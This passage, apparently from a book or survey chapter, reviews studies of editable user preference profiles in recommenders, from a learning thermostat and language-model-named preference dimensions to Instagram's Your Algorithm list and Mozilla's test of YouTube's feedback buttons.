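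More detail did not help much. A link on the profiles page opened four interactive charts showing how each adjustment had changed the line and how uncertain Squid's estimates were. When participants ranked six parts of the software by how much they used them, these charts came last and the profiles page came third. The shaded regions for uncertainty caused the most confusion, and two people mistook one for their comfort zone. This is a poor result for layered explanations, especially as nearly all participants had higher education and all described themselves as confident with technology.

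People also taught Squid without thinking about it. They moved the slider more than once a day on average, but one participant said that when you adjust the temperature for the moment, you may not realise the change will apply later. The earlier thermostat's button was labelled "Save & Learn", while Squid's was labelled only "Save". A correction meant for one cold evening could therefore become a lasting preference, as may have happened with the YourNews students' short-term edits.

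Resets of a single profile were rare at first, averaging 0.7 in the first three weeks. For the remaining four weeks, the researchers simulated cyberattacks, some of which fed Squid dozens of false temperature choices. They trained participants to reset an affected profile and paid households for each attack they correctly identified. The average rose to 6.1, and people looked at the profiles page more often. Participants could evidently use the control once they had a clear error to look for and knew how to respond.

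McAreavey and colleagues did not measure whether ordinary corrections made Squid's predictions more accurate. They could have tested the predictions against later slider movements, but those would have reflected cold evenings, visitors and second thoughts about the bill as well as lasting preferences.

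## Turning a model's weights into sentences that people can edit

Squid learned two numbers for each profile, so its designers could draw everything it had learned as a line on a chart. But a model that reads descriptions of films and predicts which one somebody will pick has thousands of weights, none of which has a name. *From Weights to Words*, a preprint (a paper released before peer review), presents a method for finding a few nameable preferences among those weights. The software shows these preferences to users as sentences and feeds their edits back into the model. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method with 899 people and measured whether the edits improved predictions and whether people liked the result.

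The method relies on background knowledge that language models learn from their training text. A language model asked why somebody might choose one film over another will usually give sensible reasons, and software can use those reasons to select which differences are worth naming.

### From reasons to directions

The software goes through five stages before any user arrives. For films, they work like this:

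1. The software draws 100 pairs of films from a collection. Some pairs are similar and others very different, so the possible reasons for choosing between them cover a wide range.
2. For each pair, a language model writes five reasons to choose one film and five to choose the other. Its instructions ask for general tastes, such as being drawn to slow-building tension, and rule out judgments of quality such as "It has better acting".
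3. The language model merges these thousand or so reasons into about 50 themes and condenses the themes into ten preference dimensions. Each dimension is one quality that a film can have more or less of. "Humour" and "horror" can both be dimensions, but "humour versus horror" cannot.
4. The language model compares films two at a time and judges which has more of each quality, making about 30 comparisons per film. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed, and the software discards inconsistent verdicts. A Bradley–Terry model then turns the verdicts into a score for each film.
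5. A second model has already turned each film's description into 4,096 numbers. For each dimension, the software searches for a direction in those numbers, meaning a list of 4,096 multipliers that comes as close as possible to reproducing the films' scores.

Finally, the software connects the words to the model. It uses the direction for action to calculate how much more action one film has than another from the 4,096 numbers alone. It does the same for the other nine dimensions, then fits the person's weights to those ten differences. Twenty choices are enough for a rough estimate of ten weights.

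The film dimensions were humour, action, emotional depth, suspense, science-fiction or fantasy world-building, suitability for families, visual spectacle, historical authenticity, scope of adventure, and survival under stress. The language model also described both ends of each scale. For emotional depth, its examples were *The Color Purple* at the high end and the spoof *Meet the Spartans* at the low end. The researchers also ran the software on wines, chatbot answers and moral dilemmas. For the dilemmas, it produced dimensions such as privacy, financial prudence and decisiveness.

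The fitted model uses only the ten named dimensions, so a list of ten weights describes everything it has learned about the person. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, the explanation can be both sound and complete. But the model ignores any difference between films that the ten dimensions don't cover.

### Three sentences after every choice

In the experiments, a participant picked one of two options and then saw a panel with three inferences, such as "You love emotional depth" or "You aren't into action intensity". The software chose the three dimensions on which the two options differed most, after adjusting for how much each dimension varies, and gave each dimension one of five levels. For films, the levels were "prefer to skip", "aren't into", "are indifferent to", "like" and "love". For dilemmas, they ran from "downplay" to "prioritize".

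Each sentence was based on a single choice. "You love action intensity" meant that the film a participant had just chosen had much more action than the other one. A participant who picked five quiet dramas and then a thriller could still read that she loved action. The panel therefore showed the evidence going into the model, and participants saw the model's overall conclusions only in a summary at the end of the session.

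The researchers let some participants affirm or remove each inference, and let others move it to any of the five levels. Neither group could write their own sentences or add a dimension.

### How an edit enters the model

Each level stands for a number. Suppose that the five levels for action are worth −0.6, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.6, and that the panel mentions action four times during a session. (The numbers are invented.) The software averages the four values after the user's edits:

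| Inference on the panel | All affirmed | Second and fourth removed | First and fourth changed to "love" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers to skip action | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Isn't into action | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Likes action | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Prefers to skip action | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

Removing an inference sets its value to zero, so a user can reject "prefers to skip action" but cannot say that she likes action. Removals can change the sign of the average only if the panel has also shown an inference with the opposite sign. Here, removing all three negative inferences would leave a positive average of 0.05. A user who can choose the level can reverse an inference directly.

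The software uses the ten averages as a prior, an initial estimate that the person's choices can then shift. It looks for the weights that make the following total as small as possible:

misfit to the choices + (λ/2) × (size of the weights)² + (μ/2) × (distance from the prior)²

The number μ controls how much the edits count relative to the choices. At zero the software uses only the choices, and at a very high value it uses only the edits.

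In the earlier example, a user chose film A for its emotional depth. From that one choice, software that favors small weights gives depth a weight of 1 and action a weight of −1. She then affirms "likes emotional depth" and removes "isn't into action", which leaves only depth in the prior. The software rescales the prior to the same overall size as its first estimate, giving 1.41 for depth and 0 for action. It picks the weights closest to this prior among those that explain her choice equally well, which are 1.71 for depth and −0.29 for action. The predicted probability that she will choose film C, which has more of both qualities than film D, rises from 0.50 to 0.67. If the software had deleted the inference about action outright, the probability would have risen to 0.73.

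Her edit therefore changes the system's predictions, but she can't be sure it will remove the inference completely. The remaining weights do adjust to account for her choice, unlike the keyword weights in YourNews.

The rescaling stretches or shrinks all ten averages together, so only their relative strengths matter. If a user's edits halved every average, her prior would not change. She can therefore tell the software that she cares less about action than about humour, but not that all her tastes are mild.

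### Two experiments

Wojtowicz and colleagues preregistered two experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance. In one, 450 people read moral dilemmas and chose the action that was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch right now. Everyone made 20 choices. About a third of the participants in each experiment never saw the panel, another third could affirm or remove inferences, and the rest could choose levels.

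The group without the panel provided a test of the named dimensions. The software fitted each person's choices once with the named dimensions and once with ten random directions through the same 4,096 numbers. For the other groups, it used the named dimensions both times, once with the person's edits and once without. The table shows how held-out accuracy changed:

| Change in held-out accuracy, in percentage points | Moral dilemmas | Films |
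|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Affirm-or-remove edits added | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Five-level edits added | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Each choice counts for five points, so the named dimensions added about 1.5 correct predictions per person. Affirming and removing inferences about dilemmas added nearly one more, and choosing levels for films added 0.5.

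Principal component analysis is harder to beat than random directions. This standard technique finds the directions along which the options vary most but does not name them. The named dimensions predicted choices better than these directions for dilemmas and about equally well for films, so they were easier to read without being less accurate.

The comparisons with and without edits used the same people's choices, so differences between people can't explain the gains. These comparisons don't show which way of editing is better. Affirming and removing came out ahead on dilemmas, but judging from the reported effect sizes, that gap could easily be chance. The five levels came out ahead on films, and that gap is harder to attribute to chance.

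These figures also depend on tuning done after the experiments. The researchers chose μ and other settings by finding what worked best on part of the sample, then tested them on the rest. During the sessions, the software used fixed settings, which usually gave the edits more weight than the tuned settings did. With the fixed settings, only the affirm-or-remove edits on dilemmas produced a significant improvement, of 1.8 points. Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend a pilot with about 50 people before using the method in a new domain.

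### People preferred a profile that predicted no better

At the end of the session, participants in the groups with the panel saw two summaries of their preferences side by side. One came from the model with their edits and one from the model without. They rated which was more accurate on a six-point scale, without knowing which was which. They also rated one prediction from each model for accuracy. In the table, positive endorsement figures favour the model with edits, and the accuracy figures are for the settings that produced what people saw:

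| Group | Preference for the summary | Advantage in rated prediction | Change in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | 0.47 | 0.43 | +1.8 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | 0.64 | 0.81 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Films, affirm or remove | 1.07 | 0.70 | +0.1 (not significant) |
| Films, five levels | 1.37 | 0.52 | +0.5 (not significant) |

All eight endorsement results were statistically significant. People preferred the edited summary about twice as strongly for films as for dilemmas, although the film edits improved accuracy less.

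The mismatch is clearest in the film group that could affirm or remove inferences, because tuning did not help there either. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the reported effect size runs from about −2.1 to +0.7 points, so the experiment is unlikely to have missed a large gain. In the five-level film group, edits did improve accuracy after tuning, but people most liked the summary from a version whose improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

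One explanation is that people recognised their own answers. They had each just responded to about 60 inferences, and only the edited summary reflected those responses. They could have preferred it just because they remembered what they had clicked, without any special insight into their taste.

People can also endorse a description of themselves that is wrong. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick questionnaire that secretly reversed two of each participant's answers to moral questions. 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and people often argued for the opposite of their original answers. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* describes an earlier experiment in which a researcher swapped the photograph a participant had chosen for another, and participants noticed in only 13% of the manipulated trials. The paper also reports evidence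 that people can detect a switch without mentioning it, so silence is a poor measure of belief. These experiments show why someone might accept a false summary, but they don't explain why that person would prefer one summary to another.

A second possibility is that the edits were right and the choices were a poor test of them. Participants said which film they would rather watch "right now", and someone who loves serious drama may want a comedy this evening. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, people's accounts of their taste matched their choices less well for films than for homes, which could be because film choices depend more on mood. If so, endorsement might be the better measure. But the five-level edits did improve film predictions after tuning, so the choices must have been consistent enough to reveal a useful edit.

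The affirm-or-remove buttons may also have been too crude. A viewer who disagrees with "You aren't into suspense" can remove the inference but cannot say that she loves suspense. That would explain why the five levels helped with films, but not why affirming and removing worked at least as well on dilemmas.

People may also have understood a word differently from how the software measured it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found a similar mismatch in a dataset called PRISM, in which 1,396 people rated how important seven qualities of chatbot answers were to them, such as being factual or creative, and then rated actual answers. People who prioritised a quality did not reliably give higher ratings to answers that scored higher on a text-based measure of it, but they did give higher ratings to answers from chatbots that other participants perceived as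 strong on that quality. The stated priorities were meaningful, but the text measures mostly failed to capture what people meant by them.

A similar problem with films could leave people happy with the sentences while the predictions stayed the same. There is a hint of this in Wojtowicz and colleagues' data. They located each direction a second way, by subtracting the average low-scoring option from the average high-scoring one, and checked how closely the two results agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the film dimensions scored 0.56 to 0.70 and the dilemma dimensions 0.72 to 0.83. But the film directions came from only 100 films, compared with 300 actions for the dilemmas, and the smaller sample alone could have made the film directions less precise.

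Simulations give another reason not to blame the film viewers. Wojtowicz and colleagues created artificial participants with known preferences, who gave the right feedback about nine times out of ten. Under the live settings, this feedback improved film predictions by only 1.2 points in either mode, compared with 3.7 and 5.7 points for dilemmas. The figures are rough, with 50 artificial participants per group, but they suggest that even mostly correct edits could improve film predictions only slightly. A small change in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people edited badly.

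Recognition probably explains some of the preference, and the film settings probably explain some of the missing accuracy. The ratings of individual predictions can't show how much, because each person rated only one prediction from each model, for different pairs of films, and the software favoured pairs on which the models disagreed and one of them was confident. People also saw each prediction before saying which film they would choose, so they may have judged it against the sentences they had just approved. Asking them to choose first would have been a fairer test.

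### What the comparison leaves out

The experiments had no group for whom the software affirmed every inference automatically. A person who clicks "affirm" every time still creates a prior, which contains the average differences between the options she chose and the ones she rejected. The software could calculate these without asking her anything. The prior might make a model with only 20 choices to learn from more stable, improve its predictions and produce a more sensible summary. Some of the 4.5-point gain on dilemmas could therefore have come from the prior itself, and some from what people removed. The equivalent film group showed no gain, which suggests that such a prior does not help everywhere.

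The paper also doesn't say whether the software ignored a person's feedback on a choice when predicting that choice. If it didn't, the test was too easy, because the levels on the panel depended on which option she had picked. The film result is again fairly weak evidence against a large effect. Wojtowicz and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone could check this and calculate the accuracy of an automatically affirmed prior without recruiting new participants. Finding out whether people would like the resulting summary would take another experiment.

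The researchers also did not compare editing with making more choices. In the time it took to read and judge three sentences, a participant could perhaps have compared another pair of films. As with the message sorter, the quicker method does not necessarily work best in the long run.

### When the edits would be useful

The edits helped most when the software had few choices to learn from. When Wojtowicz and colleagues refitted the models with fewer than 20 choices, the version with edits was much more accurate at first, and the two versions converged as choices were added. This makes the method most promising for new customers or for decisions people make rarely. A streaming service with years of someone's viewing history would gain less accuracy from edits, although the viewer might still want to correct or restrict what it has inferred.

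Even for new customers, the advantage could be smaller in a commercial product. The experimental software learned each participant's weights from that person alone, while a commercial service can start from the choices of millions of other people. Chen and colleagues started with a model based on everybody's ratings and tested adding several kinds of information about each person, including stated priorities and earlier ratings. The most helpful kind improved held-out predictions by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11. Their study had a median of only six conversations per person, and tastes in chatbot answers may differ less than tastes in films, so the figures do not apply directly to films. They do show that an edit can add more when the software has no data about other people.

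The participants were also better prepared than most users would be. Before the main task, they answered five practice questions about which of two options had more of a certain quality, and the software marked their answers right if they agreed with the language model's scores. This taught them how the software used terms such as "emotional depth", which someone who found the same sentences on a settings page would have to guess.

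The named dimensions also leave out most of the differences between options. The table shows how much of the variation in the 4,096 numbers they cover, how that compares with the best possible set of the same size, and how independent the dimensions are of each other, where 1 means no overlap:

| Domain | Dimensions | Variation covered | Share of the best possible coverage | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
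| Moral dilemmas | 10 | 15% | 58% | 0.88 |
| Films | 10 | 15% | 47% | 0.84 |
| Wines | 15 | 17% | 53% | 0.90 |
| Chatbot answers | 15 | 6% | 14% | 0.54 |

Low coverage does not necessarily make predictions worse, because many differences between two descriptions have nothing to do with anyone's taste. The named dimensions covered about half as much variation in films as the best possible set but predicted choices about as well. However, if someone chooses films mainly for a favourite actor, none of the ten names will show it, and the software may attribute their choices to humour or spectacle instead.

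Chatbot answers are the hardest case because the fifteen dimensions cover little and overlap a good deal. "Practicality" is the least independent, so someone who lowers it may also change what the model predicts about other qualities she meant to keep. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test the chatbot dimensions with people, so it is unknown whether users could correct a chatbot's preference model this way.

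### Labelling what raters reward

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) begin with patterns in the numbers and look for words to describe them. This reverses the order used by Wojtowicz and colleagues, who begin with reasons in words and look for matching directions in the numbers. Movva and colleagues studied seven collections of human judgments that developers use to train chatbots, so their labels describe what groups of raters reward.

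Their software uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to break the numerical difference between two answers down into a few recurring features. It uses 32 features for each collection, and about four apply to a typical pair of answers. A language model looks at five pairs that strongly show a feature and writes a description, such as "uses emojis". Another language model applies the description to new pairs, and the software discards the description if the results don't match the feature. The software then estimates how much each feature affects an answer's chance of being preferred, taking length into account.

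These readable features improved on guessing by 67% as much as a full reward model did. They also showed that on LMArena, a website where the public votes on chatbot answers, a refusal reduced an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The answers that beat refusals were often unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in up to 1,000 such comparisons on everyone's behalf and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests.

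An accurate label can still give the wrong idea of what people want. In a collection called Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability reduced an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. A profile might turn this into "You dislike sustainability", yet 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. After looking at the examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that the raters were probably rejecting sustainability advice because it was irrelevant to the question. A rater who saw the sentence could have corrected it by adding "only when I didn't ask about it", but she couldn't do that with just a remove button or a choice of five levels.

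Averages over raters also hide disagreements. Most people in the same collection preferred bulleted lists, but the researchers estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning this one preference for each person improved predictions by a little over one point after 16 conversations. Movva and colleagues argue that a developer could personalise harmless features such as formatting but not political views, which would restrict personalisation by design.

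The evidence that people understand these labels is limited. Three machine-learning researchers reviewed 47 predictive features and judged all of them interpretable and 41 helpful. In a separate check, a language model matched 60% of raters' own written explanations to at least one feature present in the pair, compared with 33% when the features were chosen at random. No lay users tried to find or correct a mistake.

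The wording of an editable profile may matter as much as the method that produces it. Chen and colleagues found that participants who asked for shorter answers in some conversations also gave length less weight in others, while their ratings of broad priorities such as helpfulness did not predict how they felt about length. Only 7% of participants made a detectable request for shorter answers, so most people would need prompting to state this preference. If the pattern holds, "You prefer short answers" would give a chatbot more usable information than "You value clarity", and users could check it against their next answer.

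## Instagram's editable interest list and research on text profiles

Wojtowicz and colleagues kept a numerical model of taste and attached words to it. A recommender can also use a text description as the model. One language model writes a paragraph about the user's taste, and a second uses that paragraph to choose recommendations. If the second model has no other information about the user, the paragraph is the whole preference model, so editing it should directly affect the recommendations.

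*SciNUP* (Arustashvili and Balog, 2025) traces how this idea developed. Early versions filled in sentence templates with keywords or tags. In 2022 Filip Radlinski and colleagues proposed replacing the hidden list of numbers that usually describes a user with free text. In 2024 Jerome Ramos and colleagues built such a system from people's reviews of films and hotels. They asked people whether the profiles were fluent, informative, concise and relevant, but the answers can't show whether an edit works. *SciNUP* also mentions a music study that found only a weak correlation between how well a text profile seemed to represent someone and how good the resulting recommendations were.

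### A rewritten profile that left the ranking alone

In Ramos and colleagues' system, the second model reads the profile and predicts how many stars out of five the person would give a film. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) rebuilt the system in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* and confirmed that it predicted ratings about as well as the original paper reported. They then tested whether its recommendations changed to match edits to the profile.

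They wrote three versions of a profile. The first described someone who likes romantic comedies with authentic love stories. The second added action scenes and fast-paced thrillers, and the third replaced everything with a taste for crime and mystery. The system then predicted ratings for 330 films, 110 from each of three genres:

| Films | Predicted stars, romance profile | Change after adding action | Change after switching to crime |
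|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 4.10 | +0.19 | +0.06 |
| Action | 4.01 | +0.20 | +0.07 |
| Crime | 4.00 | +0.20 | +0.09 |

Both edits raised the ratings of all three genres by about the same amount. Crime films gained slightly more than the others when the profile switched to crime, but the difference could easily be chance. Crime films' share of the top 50 rose from 28% to 30%.

A predicted rating can be split into four parts:

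predicted rating = overall average + this user's generosity + this film's general appeal + match between user and film.

Raising a user's generosity adds the same amount to every film's predicted rating, so the order stays the same. Only the match between profile and film can give two users different rankings. Across 25 profiles and 24 films, this match accounted for 16% of the variation in predicted ratings, and 4% when the model had film titles but no descriptions. Differences in generosity between profiles accounted for nearly half of the variation. Someone who rewrote her profile would therefore get much the same list of films, with slightly higher predicted ratings.

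Mamie and van den Bergh blame the model's training examples, which were all films that people had chosen to watch and review. No example paired a romance fan with a horror film she would avoid, so the model could do well by learning which users give high ratings and which films get them. The usual accuracy test had the same gap, because the model only had to rank films the user had already chosen. In a harder test, the researchers mixed one film a user had liked with 99 she had never reviewed. Guessing would put the liked film at the 50th percentile on average. The profile model put it at the 54th, or the 51st when it also had film descriptions. Ranking films by popularity put it at the 70th, and a conventional recommender trained to rank films put it at the 81st.

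So the system hardly personalised its recommendations, with or without edits. Training the profile model to rank films might solve this, but the researchers have not tried it. They also wrote the edits themselves, and no users took part. This matters little, because a system that does not respond to a complete change of genre is unlikely to respond to the subtler changes real users would make.

### Asking for less is harder than asking for more

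Recommenders of this type can follow edits if a general-purpose language model does the scoring. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1, a small open model, a profile based on the first 50 films in a person's history. They added a sentence such as "The user does not want to see Mystery movies" and had the model score 100 films, half of them mysteries. They tested 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as whether a dog dies, using ten people's histories for each.

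Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen film with the quality ranks above a randomly chosen film without it. If the recommender ignores the quality, the probability is about 0.5. The table shows how much it changed after the edit:

| Request | Genres | Content warnings | Content warnings, when film descriptions mention them |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of this | +0.110 | +0.032 | +0.121 |
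| Less of this | −0.065 | −0.017 | −0.172 |

The changes were in the right direction for 89 of the 94 topics when users asked for more and for 76 when they asked for less, but most were small. On average, a user who asked to avoid something disturbing lowered its probability by less than two percentage points. Asking not to see films in which the dog dies had almost no effect.

The last column suggests that missing information about the films explains this result. A film's description rarely reveals that the dog dies, and the language model often lacked this information too. When the researchers added it to the descriptions, the effect of asking for less became ten times as large. A user can therefore understand her profile, make a correct edit and still get the wrong films, because the system can't identify which films the edit applies to.

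A faster ranking method turns the profile and each film's description into numbers and recommends the films whose numbers are most similar to the profile's. It did worse, because asking for less of something produced more of it (+0.047). Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of mysteries, even a negative one, makes a profile more similar to descriptions of mysteries than no mention would. A user who writes that they dislike a subject could therefore get more of it than one who doesn't mention it.

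The researchers also left out 53 content warnings because the language model often refused to write about them or misinterpreted them. Refusals were especially common for prejudice, graphic images and some mental health topics, some of which people may have good reasons to control.

No users took part in this test either. The researchers generated the edits from templates or with a language model. Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, where they build text profiles from film trailers, product photographs and music. Simulated edits are a good way to test whether a system follows clear instructions, but they can't show what people would want to change.

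### What film fans changed

In *Co-Authoring the Self*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave users text profiles on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by University of Minnesota researchers. Each profile had three editable boxes, for the user's recent interests, films they had long enjoyed and films they had long disliked. For eight weeks in spring 2025, users could open their profile from a button on the home page, and a pop-up told them about it when they first logged in.

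Of the 1,775 active users who visited the site in that time, 216 (about 12%) edited their profile at least once. They made an average of 1.9 edits each, and one person made 12. Active users had logged in more than 12 times and rated more than 20 films in the previous year, so they were probably more interested in their film profiles than most people would be.

Some of the sentences clearly needed editing. One profile said the user generally did not favour films starring Michael J. Fox, Michael Keaton or Michael Moore, who seem to have little in common except their first name. The user deleted the first two and kept Michael Moore. Another user read that she disliked films with strong female characters such as Sarah Michelle Gellar, and replaced the sentence with "Reality TV is garbage".

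Before the trial, three researchers checked 100 sets of summaries and judged 98% of them factually consistent with their source material. The source material was groups of tags that software had assembled from the films a person rated highly or poorly. The check could only catch mistakes the language model made when it turned these tags into sentences. If a group of tags made no sense, a sentence could describe it accurately and still be wrong about the person.

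The edits also show that free text lets people make precise corrections that neither a "remove" button nor a five-level scale allows, such as deleting two names from a list of three. But a system has to interpret whatever people write, and the fast ranking method that Zhou and colleagues tested might well recommend more reality TV to someone who writes "Reality TV is garbage."

On MovieLens, editing the profile did not change the recommendations, because Sun and colleagues did not connect the profile to the recommender. The software used the edits only when it wrote the next version of the profile. The trial is therefore evidence of how many people edit and what they change, but not of whether their changes would have improved the recommendations.

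### Your Algorithm

The largest attempt to connect the two is Instagram's Your Algorithm feature. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), it opened to American users on 10 December 2025. It first covered Reels, the app's short videos. Instagram extended it in April 2026 to Explore, where people look for new accounts and subjects, and in June to the main feed. It is available worldwide in English.

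Users tap an icon and see a summary of the topics Instagram has inferred they care about. They can ask for more or less of a topic, or type in a new one, and the change applies to all three parts of the app. Some posts also have a label such as "From Running", which shows the interest behind the recommendation and links to the controls.

Goodwin reports in *Instagram now lets users tell the algorithm what they want* that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said people using such feeds often feel a lack of control. The recommender learns from what they tap, watch and share, but they have had little chance to tell it what they want. Mosseri said language models made the new list possible because they can describe groups of related posts in plain language. Instagram is also developing controls for people, moods and types of content.

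Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe the system behind the list. They all work at Meta, Instagram's owner, and the figures below are the company's own. The system builds and maintains the list in four steps:

1. A language model reads a condensed record of the user's recent activity and proposes interests.
2. For each proposal, the software searches the user's history for activity that supports it. It discards proposals with too little support and merges those that rest on the same activity.
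3. It ranks the interests that remain and displays some of them.
4. It stores the user's additions and removals separately, and later inferences cannot overwrite them.

In the paper's example, a user removes "Reality TV" and adds "Painting". The system doesn't require past activity to support an interest she adds herself, since she may never have watched a video about painting. It uses the word to search for videos and boosts them in the ranking, because the ordinary recommender has no evidence yet that she will like them. It also counts how many painting videos she has seen recently, so that they don't take over her feed.

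Instagram finds videos using the same entries that the user reads, so the list is more faithful to how the system works than a description written afterwards. But the list is far from complete, because the ordinary recommender, which uses numbers people can't read, still supplies much of the feed, and the system uses more interests than it displays. A user can't remove an entry she can't see, though she can type in the topic and ask for less of it.

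The "From Running" label could name an interest that had nothing to do with why the video was recommended. The software can match a video to one of the user's interests even if the ordinary recommender found it for other reasons, and Instagram may base the label on that match. Neither Instagram nor Guo and colleagues say how the app decides when to show the label.

### Why some of the listed interests were wrong

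Guo and colleagues had 393 users rate 7,261 displayed interests, about 18 each, and the users called about 88.5% of them accurate. The average list therefore had about two wrong entries. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose these users. For the entries that users rejected, it gives the reasons:

| Reason | Share of rejected interests |
|---|---|
| Had viewed the content without being interested | 41% |
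| Interest was only passing | 29% |
| No personal interest | 21% |
| Other | about 9% |

Searching for supporting activity can't reveal the most common mistake, which is inferring an interest from something a person watched for another reason. If someone watches three fishing videos because her brother sent them, the search will find three pieces of evidence that she is interested in fishing. Watching more videos from him would make the false inference look stronger, and only she can say why she watched them.

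Passing interests cause a different difficulty. Someone who planned a wedding last spring was interested in wedding dresses, so the inference was correct but is now out of date. If she removes the topic, the system will keep it off her list until she says otherwise. This prevents the system from undoing her correction, as could happen with Google's "Fewer" option for ads, but it also means she has to restore the topic herself if she starts planning another wedding.

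Some accurate entries are still unwelcome. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of thousands of American users of a video platform. A language model described groups of videos that each person had watched. Over 80% of respondents said the description fitted the videos very or extremely closely, but 71% expressed strong interest in seeing more on the topic. The model made errors similar to Instagram's, such as listing outdated interests and inferring interests from occasional viewing. It also left out some main interests and repeated others.

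Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, designed controls that would address the causes of such errors instead of the individual entries. With one set of sliders, a user could give less weight to what she watches and more to the topics she follows. Another setting would let her choose whether recommendations rely on her recent or long-term behaviour. A "data diary" would show how her searches and skips had changed what she saw, and a coloured icon on each video would show which type of data had contributed most to its recommendation.

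These controls seem well suited to the first two reasons in the table, but a slider that discounts everything she has watched would weaken true inferences along with the false one about fishing. Wu and colleagues interviewed 19 people about a clickable mock-up of the design, which looked like TikTok but had no working recommender. Participants said the features helped them understand how their data affected recommendations and would make them trust the system more. Because the sliders did not change any recommendations, these answers describe what people would like to have but can't show whether anyone would set the sliders well.

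### What a shorter list leaves out

Setting how much evidence the system should require before it lists an interest is partly a choice between listing wrong interests and leaving out real ones. Guo and colleagues compared three minimum requirements on precision, the share of listed interests that were correct, and recall, the share of the person's interests that were listed. They judged correctness against a fuller list that a language model had written for each person.

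The last two columns below convert these percentages into numbers of entries, for a person or group with 100 interests on the fuller list. (The conversion assumes that each correct entry matches a different interest.)

| Minimum supporting activities | Precision | Recall | Correct entries | Wrong entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 46.2% | 46 | 20 |
| One | 74.5% | 41.5% | 42 | 14 |
| Three | 77.4% | 28.7% | 29 | 8 |

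Requiring one supporting activity removes slightly more wrong entries than correct ones. Raising the requirement from one to three removes about 13 correct entries and 6 wrong ones. Meta chose three because it prioritized the precision of what users see.

That may be a sensible choice for a page that people will judge by its mistakes, but omissions are harder to notice than errors. A user can object to a wrong entry such as "fishing" as soon as she sees it on her list, but she has to realize without prompting that jazz, which she loves, is missing. An accuracy rating like Meta's 88.5% reflects only wrong entries, so a company could raise it further by listing only the most obvious interests.

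The two sets of figures also can't be compared directly, because the 88.5% comes from users judging the entries the system had picked as its best for display, while the 77.4% was measured against a standard supplied by a language model.

### Whether the feed follows the edit

Users who watched more than ten videos after adding new interests got at least one matching video that same day for 79.6% of those interests, on average. A separate language model judged that 87.2% of the videos matched to an added interest were about that interest.

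Some of those videos would have arrived anyway. People often add interests that they already have, and popular topics turn up in most feeds. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a randomised test. One group of users had the full system, and four other groups had versions with more and more parts switched off:

| Part switched off, in this order | Fall in same-day delivery, in percentage points |
|---|---|
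| Higher ranking for videos that match new interests | 8.7 |
| Reserved places near the top of the feed | 11.1 |
| Filters for removed topics, and related rules | no measurable change |
| Special search for matching videos | 13.7 |
| All of these | 33.5 |

The order of removal affects the separate figures but not the total, because each figure measures the effect of removing one part after the earlier ones are gone. For example, reserved places might matter more or less if the special search had been switched off first.

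Because users were randomly assigned to versions, the 33.5 points are good evidence that adding an interest changes what Instagram shows. None of the other large platforms discussed so far has published a comparable test of its controls. Subtracting the 33.5 points from 79.6% suggests that users would have seen a matching video for very roughly 46% of new interests without any of these parts, though the two measures use slightly different definitions. So a user who adds "painting" and sees a painting video that evening can't be sure her edit caused it.

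There is less evidence on removals. Meta already filtered out videos on topics that a user had removed. In a second randomised test, it also ranked videos similar to those topics lower, and measured the share of removed topics that still appeared in recommendations. Compared with the existing filter alone, this reduced that share by 11.8% on the same day, 21.8% after a week, 15.3% after two weeks and 24.0% after four.

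These are relative reductions, and the paper doesn't report how often removed topics reappeared under the old filter. If half of them came back on the same day, about 44% would still come back under the new filter. If only one in fifty came back, the problem was already small. The test also didn't include people whose removals had no effect, so it doesn't show how much the removal control achieves overall.

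### YouTube's buttons

Outsiders had earlier tested removals on YouTube. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, describe an experiment by the Mozilla Foundation, which makes a browser extension for studying YouTube's recommendations. The study had 22,722 volunteers. When they rejected a video, the researchers checked whether YouTube went on to recommend similar ones, using research assistants and a machine learning model to judge similarity. The experiment was randomised, and the researchers estimated what share of these unwanted recommendations each of YouTube's own controls prevented:

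| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

The button whose name best describes what the volunteers wanted had the least effect. In December 2021, one volunteer removed from their watch history a video about a grandmother who ate raw cookie dough. Over the next three months, YouTube kept recommending similar medical stories, about people who had eaten silica gel, glow sticks or gas station sushi. Many of the 2,758 respondents to Mozilla's survey had concluded from experiences like this that the buttons did nothing.

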